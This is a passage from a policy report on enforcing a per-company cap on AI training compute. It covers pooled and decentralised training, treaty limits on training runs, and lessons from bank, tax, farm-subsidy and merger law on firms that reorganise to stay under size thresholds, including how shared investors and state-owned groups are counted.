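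If two or more companies train the same model under an express or implied agreement, a clause based on the first three rows might count all the compute they use for it toward the limit of each company with a right to use the model. A company that provides chips only for money is a supplier, and the rule for rented compute already counts its chips toward the customer's limit.

The clause needs an exception for published models. Many companies download free models and train them further, and without the exception a regulator might count all of them as partners of the original developer. The exception should apply only to work that starts after publication, because otherwise A, B and C could train together and escape the clause by releasing the model at the end.

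Companies could also take turns. A might train a model for four months, then pass the weights to B, which would train it for another four and pass them to C. Only 100,000 chips work on the model at any time, so over the year it gets no more compute than A could have given it alone. A cap on holdings doesn't need to cover this arrangement, as long as the three companies don't work on the model at the same time.

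### How well training works across separate sites

A rule on pooling is needed only if chips in different places can train a model together efficiently. In standard training, all the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind showed that sites could instead each train a copy of the model for many steps and combine the results only occasionally. Later results show that this works for much larger models.

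Google's April 2026 test trained a 12-billion-parameter model on eight groups of chips in four US regions. Training ran about as fast as it did with all the chips in one place. Standard training over the same connections was more than ten times slower, though *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* calls this comparison somewhat contrived because Google had reserved no extra network capacity. The connections carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, describes as relatively achievable with existing links between data centres. In a simulation of eight data centres, Google's method needed 0.84 gigabits per second and standard training needed 198.

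Covenant-72B is closer to the case of A, B and C, because its contributors were separate parties. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained by at least 70 participants, who could join and leave freely and earned rewards through a blockchain. The model performed about as well as one of similar size that Meta trained centrally in 2023. The paper also gives figures for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model trained over the internet.

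| Model | Size in parameters | Separate groups of chips | Connection | Time lost to communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | About 18% |
| Google's test (2026) | 12 billion | 8 | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Almost none |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Up to 20 at once | At most 0.5 gigabits per second down and 0.11 up | About 5.5% |

Splitting a training run can make the model worse as well as slow the training, because copies that train separately diverge and then have to be combined. In Google's tests, models of up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones, but a small model did slightly worse with 16 groups than with eight. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the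 training compute. A simple extrapolation suggests that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a central one.

Even with the full eight-site penalty, A, B and C's 300,000 chips would do the work of 200,000 in one place, twice the cap. Spread over 10,000 sites, the same chips would do the work of only 50,000, so each company would do better to train alone. Pooling is therefore most attractive to a few large companies with a few large sites, which are also the easiest for a regulator to find.

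Nobody has published a test of this kind at the size of today's largest models. Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier models. It expected the gap to last through the decade, mainly because small projects could not gather enough chips. That obstacle doesn't apply to A, B and C, which already have the chips and could lease fast fibre between their sites. In an earlier study of such links, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI judged one example, 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre, to be technically feasible. Rahman (2026) summarises the example in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*

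Covenant-72B was much smaller. Each participant was supposed to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so 20 participants would have had at least 160, or about 400 H100-equivalents, which is 0.4% of the cap. A cap could exempt pooled runs below 5,000 H100-equivalents to spare volunteers and universities the paperwork. Above that size, the compute in an open project should count toward whoever organises it and decides what the chips run, since the contributors may not know one another.

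### Limiting the training run or cluster instead

The draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) avoids most of these questions by limiting training runs. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the treaty would require monitoring of runs above 10²² total operations. It would ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations and any training above 10²⁴. An earlier proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, also set its limit per AI system.

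Under such a limit, A, B and C gain nothing by pooling, because the number of operations is the same whoever owns the chips. Shell companies and 49.9% stakes don't change that number either. The regulator needs to know who is behind a run only to decide whom to punish.

It does have to find the run, so the treaty also requires countries to register and monitor clusters of chips. The definition, in *Article II*, of the version published by the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" with more computing power than 16 H100s. Chips belong to a networked cluster if they meet any one of these conditions:

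- they are in the same place
- the total bandwidth between the machines is above 25 gigabits per second
- they are "networked to perform workloads together"

At 40% of full speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a single cluster below the threshold is a minor concern. The threshold still covers some individual servers. A Covenant-72B participant with eight B200s had about 20 H100-equivalents and would have had to register even that one machine.

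The third condition matters most for companies that pool compute. The links in Google's test ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, so a definition based only on location and bandwidth could have treated the sites as separate clusters. Rahman notes that earlier US reporting rules used a bandwidth threshold of 300 gigabits per second. The third condition covers A, B and C however slow their links are, much as "linked data centers" in the US remote-access rule need only a digital connection. But the words "any set of AI chips" literally cover any 17 H100s in the world, even if nobody has ever connected them, so a drafter should require a link or a common purpose.

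MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that an inspector who finds one small cluster may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger network. MIRI responded by adding a memory limit to the definition of a cluster that must register, so that it also covers any with more memory than 16 H100s. Rahman concludes that technical measures alone are insufficient and recommends combining chip registries with whistleblower rewards and surprise inspections.

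### What a limit on runs misses

A limit on runs does not restrict how many chips a company holds. If A had a million H100s and kept every run small, it would comply. But at 40% of full speed, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 42 minutes, so inspectors would have almost no time to react. The draft treaty deals with this by moving chips into monitored sites, as described in *Article V*, which makes the treaty much more intrusive than a cap on holdings. A government worried about one company's power would also want to limit how many chips it held, whatever they were running.

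Another gap is that the limit applies to each training run separately. With 100,000 H100s, A could train about 26 models in a week, each using 90% of the permitted operations. The treaty's definition of a training run includes large searches for the best settings, so A could not present the trials in one search as separate runs. But 26 models for different purposes would probably count separately, and A would learn something from each about how to train the next.

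Much of that learning is research, which may need many small experiments but no large run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore proposes separate bans on dangerous research, which a regulator would have to enforce by examining what researchers do. A cap on holdings restricts research less precisely because it limits the chips available for all of a company's work.

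Running a finished model, which developers call inference, also falls outside the definition of a training run, so A could use every chip it owned to run copies of a model without any of that compute counting. The boundary is harder to draw when a model's output becomes training data. Epoch AI reports that in INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project that used more than 800 separate machines, the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the model. A limit that counted only the updates would have left out four fifths of the total. The treaty counts reinforcement learning, the type of training INTELLECT-2 used, so it probably covers the compute used to generate those answers. But a company could generate data months before training and call that an ordinary use of the model.

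The two kinds of limit also need different evidence. An inspector can check A's holdings against invoices, serial numbers and electricity bills without seeing what the chips are doing. To measure a run, the inspector needs records of the work itself, which developers guard closely. A per-company cap with a clause on pooled training requires those records only when there are signs that companies are working together, so it is the less intrusive choice for a government mainly concerned with how much compute each company has. If the main concern is the danger from a single very capable model, the government also needs a limit on runs, because a company under its cap can still complete a larger run by training for longer. At 40% of full speed, A's 100,000 H100s would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours.

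## Stopping reorganisations designed to stay under the cap

Any counting rule, whether it applies to holdings, rentals or joint training runs, gives A a reason to reorganise so that its total falls. Banks, Japanese companies and American farms have done this under other size limits. Some laws have clauses against it, but most of these clauses require officials to prove why a company reorganised.

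### How Barclays and Deutsche Bank left the rule behind

Large foreign banks often own their American businesses through a US holding company. Until 2010, these holding companies were exempt from US capital requirements if the parent bank was financially healthy. Capital requirements set how much of a bank's funding must come from its owners. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main US reform after the 2008 financial crisis, ended the exemption. Barclays' US holding company had a capital ratio of 1.37% when the standard was 4%, and Barclays would have had to put in $12 billion to meet it, according to Institutional Investor's *Foreign Banks Look To Skirt U.S. Capital Requirements*.

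Barclays instead deregistered the company as a bank holding company in 2010. It put its credit-card business under one regulator and its investment bank under another, and so avoided the new requirement, according to the finance blog UICIFD (2011). Deutsche Bank did something similar in February 2012 with Taunus, its US holding company, which had $355 billion in assets. The bank had estimated that compliance might require almost $20 billion, according to Treasury & Risk's *Fed May Require Foreign Banks to Boost Capital* (2012). The Local reported that Taunus became an ordinary subsidiary and kept the same activities.

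The capital rule applied only to companies with a particular legal status, and both banks avoided it by giving up that status. Companies could avoid a compute cap on "registered AI developers" the same way, so the cap should apply to anyone who holds or uses the chips.

These are only two cases, and the motives are disputed. A Barclays spokesperson declined to call the change a direct response to the Act. A banking source quoted in *Deutsche restructures Taunus to avoid unnecessary capital movement* denied that Deutsche was evading the rules and said it wanted to avoid putting billions into a company that "would have no use for the capital". That is a business reason, but it also comes close to describing avoidance of the rule, so an official who had to prove the bank's purpose would have struggled.

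### Foreign banks and the $50 billion threshold

The Federal Reserve (2012) responded by proposing that large foreign banks put all their US subsidiaries under one intermediate holding company, which would have to meet US standards. The final rule applied from July 2016 to banks with at least $50 billion of US assets outside their branches. Banks could keep their branches, which are offices of the foreign bank itself rather than separate companies, outside the holding company.

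Some banks shrank to avoid the requirement. Société Générale had more than $50 billion in its US subsidiaries at the end of June 2015 but was below the threshold by the end of the year, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *The new US intermediate holding companies* (2018). Deutsche Bank set up the new company, but with $203 billion in assets, far less than Taunus had held.

Other banks moved assets into their branches. *Foreign banks' asset reallocation* (Paligorova and Temesvary, 2021) compared banks that had no US holding company before the rule with banks that already had one and so had little to change. It used quarterly data on 14 banks from late 2014 to early 2018. After the banks learned what structure they would need, branch assets grew about 27% more at those that had lacked a holding company, and the assets covered by the rule fell by about 20%.

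Fourteen banks is a small sample, and the two groups were in somewhat different businesses. Paligorova and Temesvary also did not test how much activity the banks moved abroad. The Bank for International Settlements found signs that banks did move activity abroad. In the home countries of banks with new holding companies, the share of claims on US residents that banks booked internationally, mostly offshore, rose from 24% in 2014 to 33% in 2017. In the comparison countries, it rose from 43% to 45%. These figures cover whole national banking systems, so they cannot show what any one bank did.

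If a cap counted the chips held by a company's subsidiaries but not by its foreign branches, the company could move its excess chips to those branches. The count therefore has to include every chip the group holds, whatever the country or legal form of the part that holds it.

But shrinking isn't always evasion. If A sells its excess chips to a company it has no influence over, the cap has worked. *FBOs get smaller, simpler and easier to resolve* reports that when four foreign banks' US holding companies shrank by 16% to 41%, the Federal Reserve noted that they had also become easier to wind down in bankruptcy.

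### Banks just below $10 billion

The Dodd-Frank Act also set a $10 billion asset threshold, above which a bank faces an additional regulator, a cap on its debit-card fees and annual stress tests. Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, looked at banks with assets between $9 billion and $11 billion in the five years or so before and after the Act. The share of quarterly observations below $10 billion rose from 48% before the Act to 77% after it. The share of banks just under the threshold that crossed it and stayed above it for the next four quarters fell from about 15% to 7%.

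No such shift appeared between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion, so the threshold is a likely cause. But the analysis doesn't show how the banks stayed small. A bank would appear in the data with $9.9 billion whether it complied by making fewer loans or broke the rule by hiding loans in a sister company. There were too few banks at the $50 billion threshold to draw any conclusion, and a compute cap would probably also affect only a handful of companies.

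*Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds made fewer new loans and charged higher interest. *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* (Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti, 2021) found that banks' growth slowed as they approached $10 billion in assets, then sped up as they crossed it, mainly because they bought other banks. *What Explains Bank Asset Growth Since the Global Financial Crisis?* (Marsh and Jacobs, 2026) found a similar pattern over a longer period. Of the banks that started below $10 billion in 2010, 61 had crossed by the end of 2024. Of those, 57 stayed below $50 billion, and the typical one grew by 9.9% a year, but by only 4.6% without mergers. These simple comparisons cannot separate the effect of the threshold from other reasons to merge.

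The International Center for Law & Economics (2026) criticises fixed thresholds for creating "compliance cliffs" that distort how firms behave. A cap creates a steeper cliff, because a bank can cross $10 billion and pay for the extra supervision, whereas A may not lawfully cross 100,000 chips. A can grow only by persuading the government to raise the cap or by getting around it. Many companies will stay just below the limit, so an inspector should not treat a total of 99,000 chips as evidence of wrongdoing.

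### Japanese companies that split for $15,000 a year

Japan introduced a 3% value-added tax in April 1989. Companies with annual sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) could use a simplified calculation, which assumed that their purchases were 80% of their sales. A company that bought less than that paid too little tax. For a typical manufacturer just under the threshold, the saving was about $15,000 a year. A larger company could get the benefit by splitting into smaller ones.

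Onji (2006), in *The response of firms to eligibility thresholds*, tested whether companies reorganised to stay under the tax's 500 million yen threshold. He first compared the sizes of about 15,000 companies a year before and a year after the tax began, and found a new cluster just below the threshold. He then examined 7,619 subsidiaries that 1,842 parent companies founded between 1985 and 1998. He estimated that the tax accounted for 10.7% to 12.7% of the companies founded between July 1988 and March 1991. The response peaked 8 to 16 months after the tax began.

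One trucking group set up a subsidiary in November 1988, five months before the tax started. The subsidiary shared a telephone number, an address and a head with an existing one, and the two had combined sales of 529 million yen, just over the threshold. The group set up another company in 1990 and merged it back in 1994, after the government had reduced the benefit.

The study has limits. Onji inferred the tax motive from company size and timing, and his sample contains only groups headed by listed companies, while most Japanese companies belong to no group. A later study, *Are SMEs Avoiding Compliance Costs?* (Suzuki and Kawakubo, 2021), attributes manufacturers' response to the thresholds mainly to the cost of paperwork, not to the tax itself. Economists with years of data disagree about why companies stayed small, so an official investigating one company will find its motive even harder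 to establish.

The study also can't show how companies would respond to a strong clause against splitting, because Japan's was weak. Tax officials combined a new company with its parent only if the founders had paid for their shares with assets instead of cash and related parties held most of the shares, so founders could avoid this by paying cash. Since companies reorganised for $15,000 a year, A will consider doing so for $5 billion worth of chips.

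### Farms that added partners

The US Department of Agriculture limits certain subsidies to $125,000 a year per person. A corporation gets one limit however many shareholders it has, but each partner in a general partnership can have a separate limit if that partner is "actively engaged in farming". Partners can qualify by contributing land, equipment or money, along with labour or management. A farm that wants more money can therefore add partners who say they help to manage it.

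GAO's *Farm Programs* (2013), a Government Accountability Office audit, found the definition of management so broad that officials had trouble deciding who qualified. A partner could contribute management without visiting the farm. One farm that received about $651,000 in 2012 had 22 members, 16 of whom claimed to be managers, according to GAO's *Farm Programs* (2018). In 2015 the 50 highest-paid farms averaged 8.3 members and $884,495 in payments, about seven times the basic limit.

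These audit figures have no comparison group, and some large farms really are run by eight people, so the figures cannot show how many partners joined because of the limit.

The department had long resisted a measurable standard for management, arguing that the time a manager spends doesn't show how much the work matters. It adopted one in 2015 after Congress ordered a change. A manager must now contribute 500 hours a year or 25% of the farm's management time, and no more than three members of a partnership can qualify through management. Farms that consist entirely of family members are exempt.

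Enforcement was also weak. State offices finished only 24% of their assigned 2009 reviews on time and 14% of those for 2010. They later became faster, but GAO's *Farm Programs* (2020) examined 27 review files and found that only six included an interview, the main way to check whether someone manages a farm. For a compute cap, the equivalent of the 22-member farm is a consortium that adds members with no real role to gain another 100,000-chip allowance for each. A regulator should give a new member an allowance only if usage records show that the member decides what its chips run.

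### Three clauses against avoidance

US merger law has the broadest of the three clauses. Under section 801.90 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), officials disregard any transaction or device "employed for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and apply the law to the substance of the deal. In one official example, a buyer acquires twenty hardware stores through five $12 million contracts on five successive days. Each contract is too small to report, but officials treat them as one sale. US foreign-investment law has almost the same clause, illustrated by a foreign company that gives an American the money to buy a business on its behalf (Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance*).

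Article 5(2) of the EU Merger Regulation has a more mechanical rule. If the same parties make two or more deals within two years, the European Commission treats the deals as one made on the date of the last, without having to show that the parties meant to avoid anything.

The third clause comes from the EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022, which places special duties on the largest online platforms. A platform normally qualifies if it exceeds set thresholds for users and for either revenue or market value. Article 13 forbids companies to split their services "in order to circumvent" these thresholds, and it allows the Commission to designate a company despite such a split. The Commission can also demand information when it suspects a split.

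| Clause | What triggers it | Do officials have to prove purpose? | Weakness under a compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| US merger rule 801.90 | Any device for avoiding the law | Yes | A can offer a business reason |
| EU two-year rule | Several deals between the same parties | No | A can wait, or use a different party |
| Digital Markets Act, Article 13 | Splitting a service to stay under the thresholds | Yes | It covers splitting but not, for example, a temporary loan of chips |

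The part of these clauses that covers purchases in instalments is less necessary under a cap on holdings. If A buys 20,000 chips in each of five contracts, all 100,000 count toward its total anyway. Disposals that A can later undo are harder to deal with.

### A spin-off that A can reverse

Company A holds 180,000 H100-equivalents when the government announces a cap of 100,000, and it has a year to comply. It moves 90,000 of them into a new company, F, and spins F off by giving F's shares to A's own shareholders in proportion to their holdings. None of A's thousands of shareholders controls it, so A and F have no common parent, and each is under the cap.

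A's total should depend on what it keeps. The table applies the earlier rules, which count rented chips toward the user's total and treat options as already exercised.

| What A keeps after the spin-off | A's total |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 90,000 |
| A supply contract for 10,000 of F's chips | 100,000 |
| A supply contract for 60,000 of F's chips | 150,000 |
| An option to buy back all of F, with or without a contract | 180,000 |

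So the spin-off with both a supply contract and an option fails to get A under the cap, even without an anti-avoidance clause. A's lawyers would therefore replace the written option with something vaguer. For example, F's loans might fall due after 14 months, with an understanding that A will then rescue F by buying it back. A keeps a contract for only 10,000 chips, and its declared total is exactly 100,000.

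Under a clause like 801.90, the regulator would have to prove that A spun off F to avoid the cap. The FTC's staff regard a change of ultimate parent as possible avoidance if it is a sham, for instance because the real ownership never passes, or if the parties undo it soon afterwards. F's shareholders really own F, so the regulator would have little evidence of avoidance until the buy-back. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured*, officials also ask whether the deal had reasons other than avoidance. A could say that investors value cloud companies and AI developers separately, which may well be true.

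An option can conceal an acquisition, as Canon's 2016 purchase of Toshiba's medical-equipment business shows. A newly created company bought the voting shares for a nominal sum, while Canon paid about $6.1 billion for an option to acquire those shares once competition authorities approved the deal. The US authorities treated this as an avoidance device, and in 2019 Canon and Toshiba settled for $5 million, which was less than a thousandth of the price and would not be enough to deter A.

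The EU's two-year rule would treat the spin-off and the buy-back 14 months later as one deal, but only if officials accepted that both were between the same parties. F's shares would have traded in the meantime, so the buy-back would involve many new sellers. The rule also dates the combined deal from the last transaction. That works for a merger review, but under a cap it would excuse the 14 months in which A should have been counted as over the limit.

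Article 13 fits the spin-off best, because A split itself to get below a threshold. The rules for a cap should copy the article's second sentence, which lets the regulator count the parts together despite the split. But the regulator would still have to deal with arguments about why A split.

### Testing purpose or effect

An effect test avoids that argument because it depends on what the seller can still do with the chips, which an inspector can determine from the contracts and usage records. The test also works against an arrangement with two motives, like Deutsche Bank's.

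The drawback is that it can catch honest sales. After a company sells a business, the buyer and seller often need each other for a while. Suppose company A sells a data centre with 90,000 chips to an independent buyer and keeps using half of them for six months while it moves its customers elsewhere. If the law counted all 90,000 toward A's total because A was still the main user, A would be in breach even though it had done what the cap required. Buyers would also pay less for chips that might count against the seller, and some sales would not happen.

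Counting only what A keeps solves most of this problem. During the six months, the 45,000 chips that A uses count toward its total and the other 45,000 do not. The regulator should count the whole business toward A's total only if A can get the rest back or still decides what the rest does.

A purpose test is more suitable for penalties. A company that misjudged a contract should have to reduce its holdings, while one that intentionally evaded the cap through a secret buy-back should also pay a fine. The test is also useful as a last resort against arrangements that nobody foresaw. Its wording should then be "one of the main purposes" rather than "the purpose", because A will nearly always have a second reason. Once the regulator has shown that a reorganisation left A with the benefit of the chips, A should have to show that it would have done the same without the cap.

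### Look-back periods

A look-back rule lets the regulator treat a disposal and a later repurchase as one event. For a compute cap it could work like this:

1. If A or an affiliate reacquires chips, or a business that holds them, within three years of disposing of them, they count toward A's total for the whole period in between.
2. For two years after a disposal, the regulator presumes that the new owner is still A's affiliate if A uses a quarter or more of its compute or financed more than half of its chips. A can rebut this by showing that it doesn't decide how the rest is used.
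3. Both rules cover disposals made after the government first published its proposal, not only those made after the law took effect.

If A bought F back after 14 months, A's total for those months under the first rule would be 180,000 chips, 80,000 over the cap. At the assumed rental price of $2 per H100 per hour, using 80,000 chips for 14 months is worth about $1.6 billion. A penalty would have to be at least that large to remove the gain.

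Three years is long enough to discourage waiting, because by then newer chips would have replaced much of what F holds. A longer period would catch few more schemes and leave honest sellers uncertain for longer. The rule also needs an exception for chips the seller is forced to take back. If a real buyer went bankrupt and A, as an unpaid seller, had to take the chips back, the chips should count toward A's total only from the day they returned.

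The early starting date matters because companies act before a law takes effect. The Japanese trucking group acted five months ahead of the tax, and the foreign banks began cutting the assets covered by the Federal Reserve's rule before they had to comply. Companies will object that the early date makes the law retroactive. To limit the unfairness, the law should consider early reorganisations only when calculating totals for the period after the cap begins, and should impose no fine for anything A held before then.

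### Year-end dips

A company can also reorganise for just a few days. If the regulator counts chips only on 31 December, A can transfer 50,000 to a friendly company in late December and take them back in January. Using average holdings makes this harder, but it lets a company exceed the cap for part of the year and offset the excess by holding fewer chips later. The table compares four ways to measure A's holdings over a year in two cases. In the first, A holds 150,000 chips but parks 50,000 elsewhere for the last week of each quarter. In the second, it holds 300,000 from January to April and none afterwards.

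| Measure | Parks 50,000 chips each quarter | Holds 300,000 chips for four months |
|---|---|---|
| Holdings on 31 December | 100,000 | 0 |
| Average of the four quarter-ends | 100,000 | 75,000 |
| Average of all days | About 146,000 | About 99,000 |
| Highest seven-day average | 150,000 | 300,000 |

Only the last measure puts A over the cap in both cases. It is also the measure proposed above for rented compute, so the regulator can add together owned and rented chips over the same seven days.

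Bank rules are more lenient. The Dodd-Frank stress tests applied only to banks that had been above $10 billion in assets for four consecutive quarters, so a single quarter at $9.9 billion could restart the count. Under current federal regulations, a foreign bank needs an intermediate holding company once its average US assets outside branches reach $50 billion, but it has until the ninth quarter after that to comply. A bank needs time to set up a new company and raise capital, but an AI developer can switch off chips much faster, and in nine quarters it could train several generations of models.

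A waiting period is more useful when a company wants to leave the reporting system. If large holders of chips have to file reports, a company that drops below the reporting threshold should keep filing for another year. Otherwise, it could sell a few chips and reorganise unobserved soon afterwards.

### Advance rulings

An honest seller needs to know before signing whether the chips will stop counting toward its total. FTC staff give similar informal advice on planned mergers. In one case, an investor wanted to put shares in a trust, partly for estate planning and partly to avoid reporting other holdings. The staff did not consider this an avoidance device because the transfer was not a sham. A compute regulator should be stricter about transfers meant to avoid reporting, because it needs to know what else an owner holds.

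Companies can exploit advice that is too general. In 2003 the FTC's staff said that special dividends, one-off payments to shareholders, could never be avoidance devices, but they later withdrew that assurance (FTC). A ruling under a cap should therefore cover only one transaction and the facts the company disclosed, and it should lapse if the company later buys the chips back or signs a new supply contract with the buyer.

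The 60-day limit suggested for rulings on control would also suit rulings on planned sales. If the regulator later changes its view, the new view should apply only to later deals, so that a company which disclosed everything doesn't end up 80,000 chips over the cap. A would have to submit its loan agreements with F and state in writing that there was no understanding about a buy-back. If A then bought F back after 14 months, that statement would be the regulator's best evidence of intent.

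## Limiting aggregation for state-owned firms and shared investors

Rules against splitting, hidden ownership and reversible sales all make a regulator count more companies together. If these rules are too broad, they also group companies that compete with each other. Suppose an investment fund owns 12% of A and 15% of G, a rival developer, and A and G each hold 90,000 H100-equivalents. Under a 10% ownership threshold, the fund is a parent of both, so the regulator counts A and G as one group with 180,000 H100-equivalents, 80,000 over the cap.

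A and G have never shared chips or plans, and A may not have wanted the fund as a shareholder, since anyone can buy shares in a listed company. To comply, they would have to agree on which of them gives up how many chips. Competition law normally forbids such agreements between rivals, because cartels work by dividing up capacity. The fund would also gain power over both companies. It could bring them back under the cap by selling its stake in A down to 9.9%, and it could ask for something in return.

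The rule proposed for financing vehicles counts no compute against an investor that has no access to the compute or the models and no say in what runs. On that principle, A and G would stay at 90,000 each. But such investors are difficult to identify, and several large shareholders of today's AI developers are hard to classify.

### Cross-holdings among AI companies

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its final prospectus put Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Neither company's shares carry votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders keep control through a single special share, which a preliminary filing projected would carry 50.1% of the votes, according to *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026).

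Amazon also has notes that it can convert into more shares, which would raise its stake to 23.6%. It can convert them only while it holds 12% or less of Anthropic, but Lichtenberg describes this as a limit that Amazon chose not to waive. A cap that treats options as already exercised should therefore count Amazon's stake as 23.6%.

Chipmakers and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the time of the listing. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) names AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC as buyers, and reports that Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, $10 billion buys only about 0.7% of the company.

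Some of the same companies own parts of OpenAI. Microsoft held about 27% at the end of 2025, according to a summary of its quarterly filing by Game Industry Library (2026). In February 2026 OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from Nvidia and SoftBank (OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026). If paid in full, the investment would give Amazon about 6% and Nvidia about 3.6%. SoftBank, which had also invested earlier, put its total stake at about 13%.

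| Owner and developer | Approximate stake | At 10% | At 25% | At 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in OpenAI | 27% at the end of 2025 | Joined | Uncertain | Separate |
| Amazon in Anthropic | 14.6%, or 23.6% with all notes converted | Joined | Separate | Separate |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% | Joined | Separate | Separate |
| SoftBank in OpenAI | 13% | Joined | Separate | Separate |
| Amazon in OpenAI | 6% | Separate | Separate | Separate |
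| Nvidia in OpenAI | 3.6% from the 2026 round | Separate | Separate | Separate |

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI may no longer meet a 25% threshold, because the new shares diluted existing owners. If Microsoft had bought none of them, its stake would have fallen from 27% to about 23.5%. OpenAI lists Microsoft among the participants in the round, so Microsoft's stake is probably between those figures. A share sale unrelated to compute could therefore move every chip in Microsoft's data centres into or out of OpenAI's total.

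At a 10% threshold, Anthropic has two rival parents, Amazon and Google. An inspector who started from Anthropic and added up everything belonging to any of its parents would put all three companies in one group. The law can prevent this by requiring a separate total for each ultimate parent. Amazon's total would then include Anthropic's chips but not Google's.

Lowering the threshold to 5% would make Amazon a parent of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are direct competitors. Index funds would be a bigger problem. Vanguard and BlackRock manage funds that buy shares in nearly every listed company, and each holds between 5% and 10% of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, so each would count as a parent of all three.

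Sovereign funds, which invest a state's money, have backed several developers but usually hold small stakes. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi, co-led OpenAI's 2026 funding round and has also invested in Anthropic. At that round's valuation, a tenth of OpenAI would have cost about $84 billion, more than any investor in the round paid.

#### Non-voting shares and commercial ties

A threshold based only on votes would treat Amazon and Google as if they owned none of Anthropic, even though they have other sources of influence. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. In the first nine months of 2026, it made about 44% of its sales through the cloud companies' marketplaces. Its prospectus describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution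 partners, and competitors". Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

These ties are a good reason for an inspector to read the contracts. But the published terms don't give Amazon or Google a right to choose what Anthropic trains, and the chips Anthropic rents from them already count toward Anthropic's total under a rule that assigns chips to whoever uses them. Broadcom's position is similar. It will accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent on chips it leases to an Anthropic subsidiary, so it carries a large financial risk without running anything on the chips.

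### When one government owns many companies

A government that owns ten developers is formally the ultimate parent of all of them. If the law counts them together, they share one allowance of 100,000 chips, but if it counts them separately, they can hold a million in total, even though a minister may be able to direct all ten.

EU merger law has a test for this, because the Commission adds up the turnover of whole groups and many European companies belong to a state. The preamble of the EU Merger Regulation requires officials to treat public and private companies alike. They should count state-owned companies together when these form one economic unit, and separately when each has an "independent power of decision". The European Commission's *Case M.7850* (2016) divides this into two questions:

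1. Does the company decide its own strategy, business plan and budget?
2. Can the state coordinate the company's commercial conduct with that of its other companies?

For the second question, officials consider whether the companies share directors and whether they have safeguards against passing each other sensitive information.

#### EDF and CGN

In earlier cases, the Commission had avoided deciding whether to count Chinese state companies together. According to Mondaq, the choice made no difference because even the combined market shares of all Chinese state companies in the sector were moderate. It did make a difference when EDF, the French electricity company, and CGN, a Chinese nuclear company, agreed to develop three nuclear plants in Britain, including Hinkley Point C. The Commission had jurisdiction only if each side had EU turnover above €250 million, and CGN by itself had less.

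China's central government owned 90% of CGN through SASAC, the agency that supervises the largest state companies, and Guangdong province owned the rest. CGN argued that it was independent. It cited a Chinese law that separates government from business and its articles of association. SASAC had appointed seven of CGN's nine directors, but under the articles it could remove them only for misconduct. CGN also had no directors in common with SASAC and had a policy against sharing confidential information with other state companies.

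The Commission was not persuaded. Other provisions of Chinese law allowed SASAC to appoint and remove senior managers, assess their work, decide their rewards and take part in major decisions. Companies had to submit their annual investment plans to SASAC and report any project they added later. There was also evidence of coordination. CGN and a state-owned competitor had formed a joint venture to market a reactor, and both belonged to an industry alliance that, according to the World Nuclear Association, the government had directed in order to reduce competition abroad.

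The Commission therefore added up the turnover of all the energy companies under central SASAC. Including ChemChina alone was enough to pass the €250 million threshold. ChemChina is mainly a chemical company, but the Commission counted it as an energy company because it owned several refineries. The Commission left open whether companies owned by provinces and cities should also count, and it approved the deal without conditions.

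Law360's *Applying EU Merger Control To Chinese State-Owned Entities* (2016) calls the decision a significant departure from earlier cases. According to Wolters Kluwer's *EU merger control complications for Chinese SOE transactions*, the decision made more deals reviewable, including some in which the Chinese buyer has little or no business in the EU. Gide (2016) warned that other state companies' activities could also complicate the review itself.

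#### Decisions that kept state companies apart

In 2017 the Commission reviewed and approved EDF's purchase of Areva's reactor business, although the French state owned a majority of both companies. If the two had been a single economic unit, the purchase would have been an internal reorganisation, with no merger to review. The Commission took the same approach in 1998, when Finland combined its state-owned oil company, Neste, with its state-owned power company, IVO.

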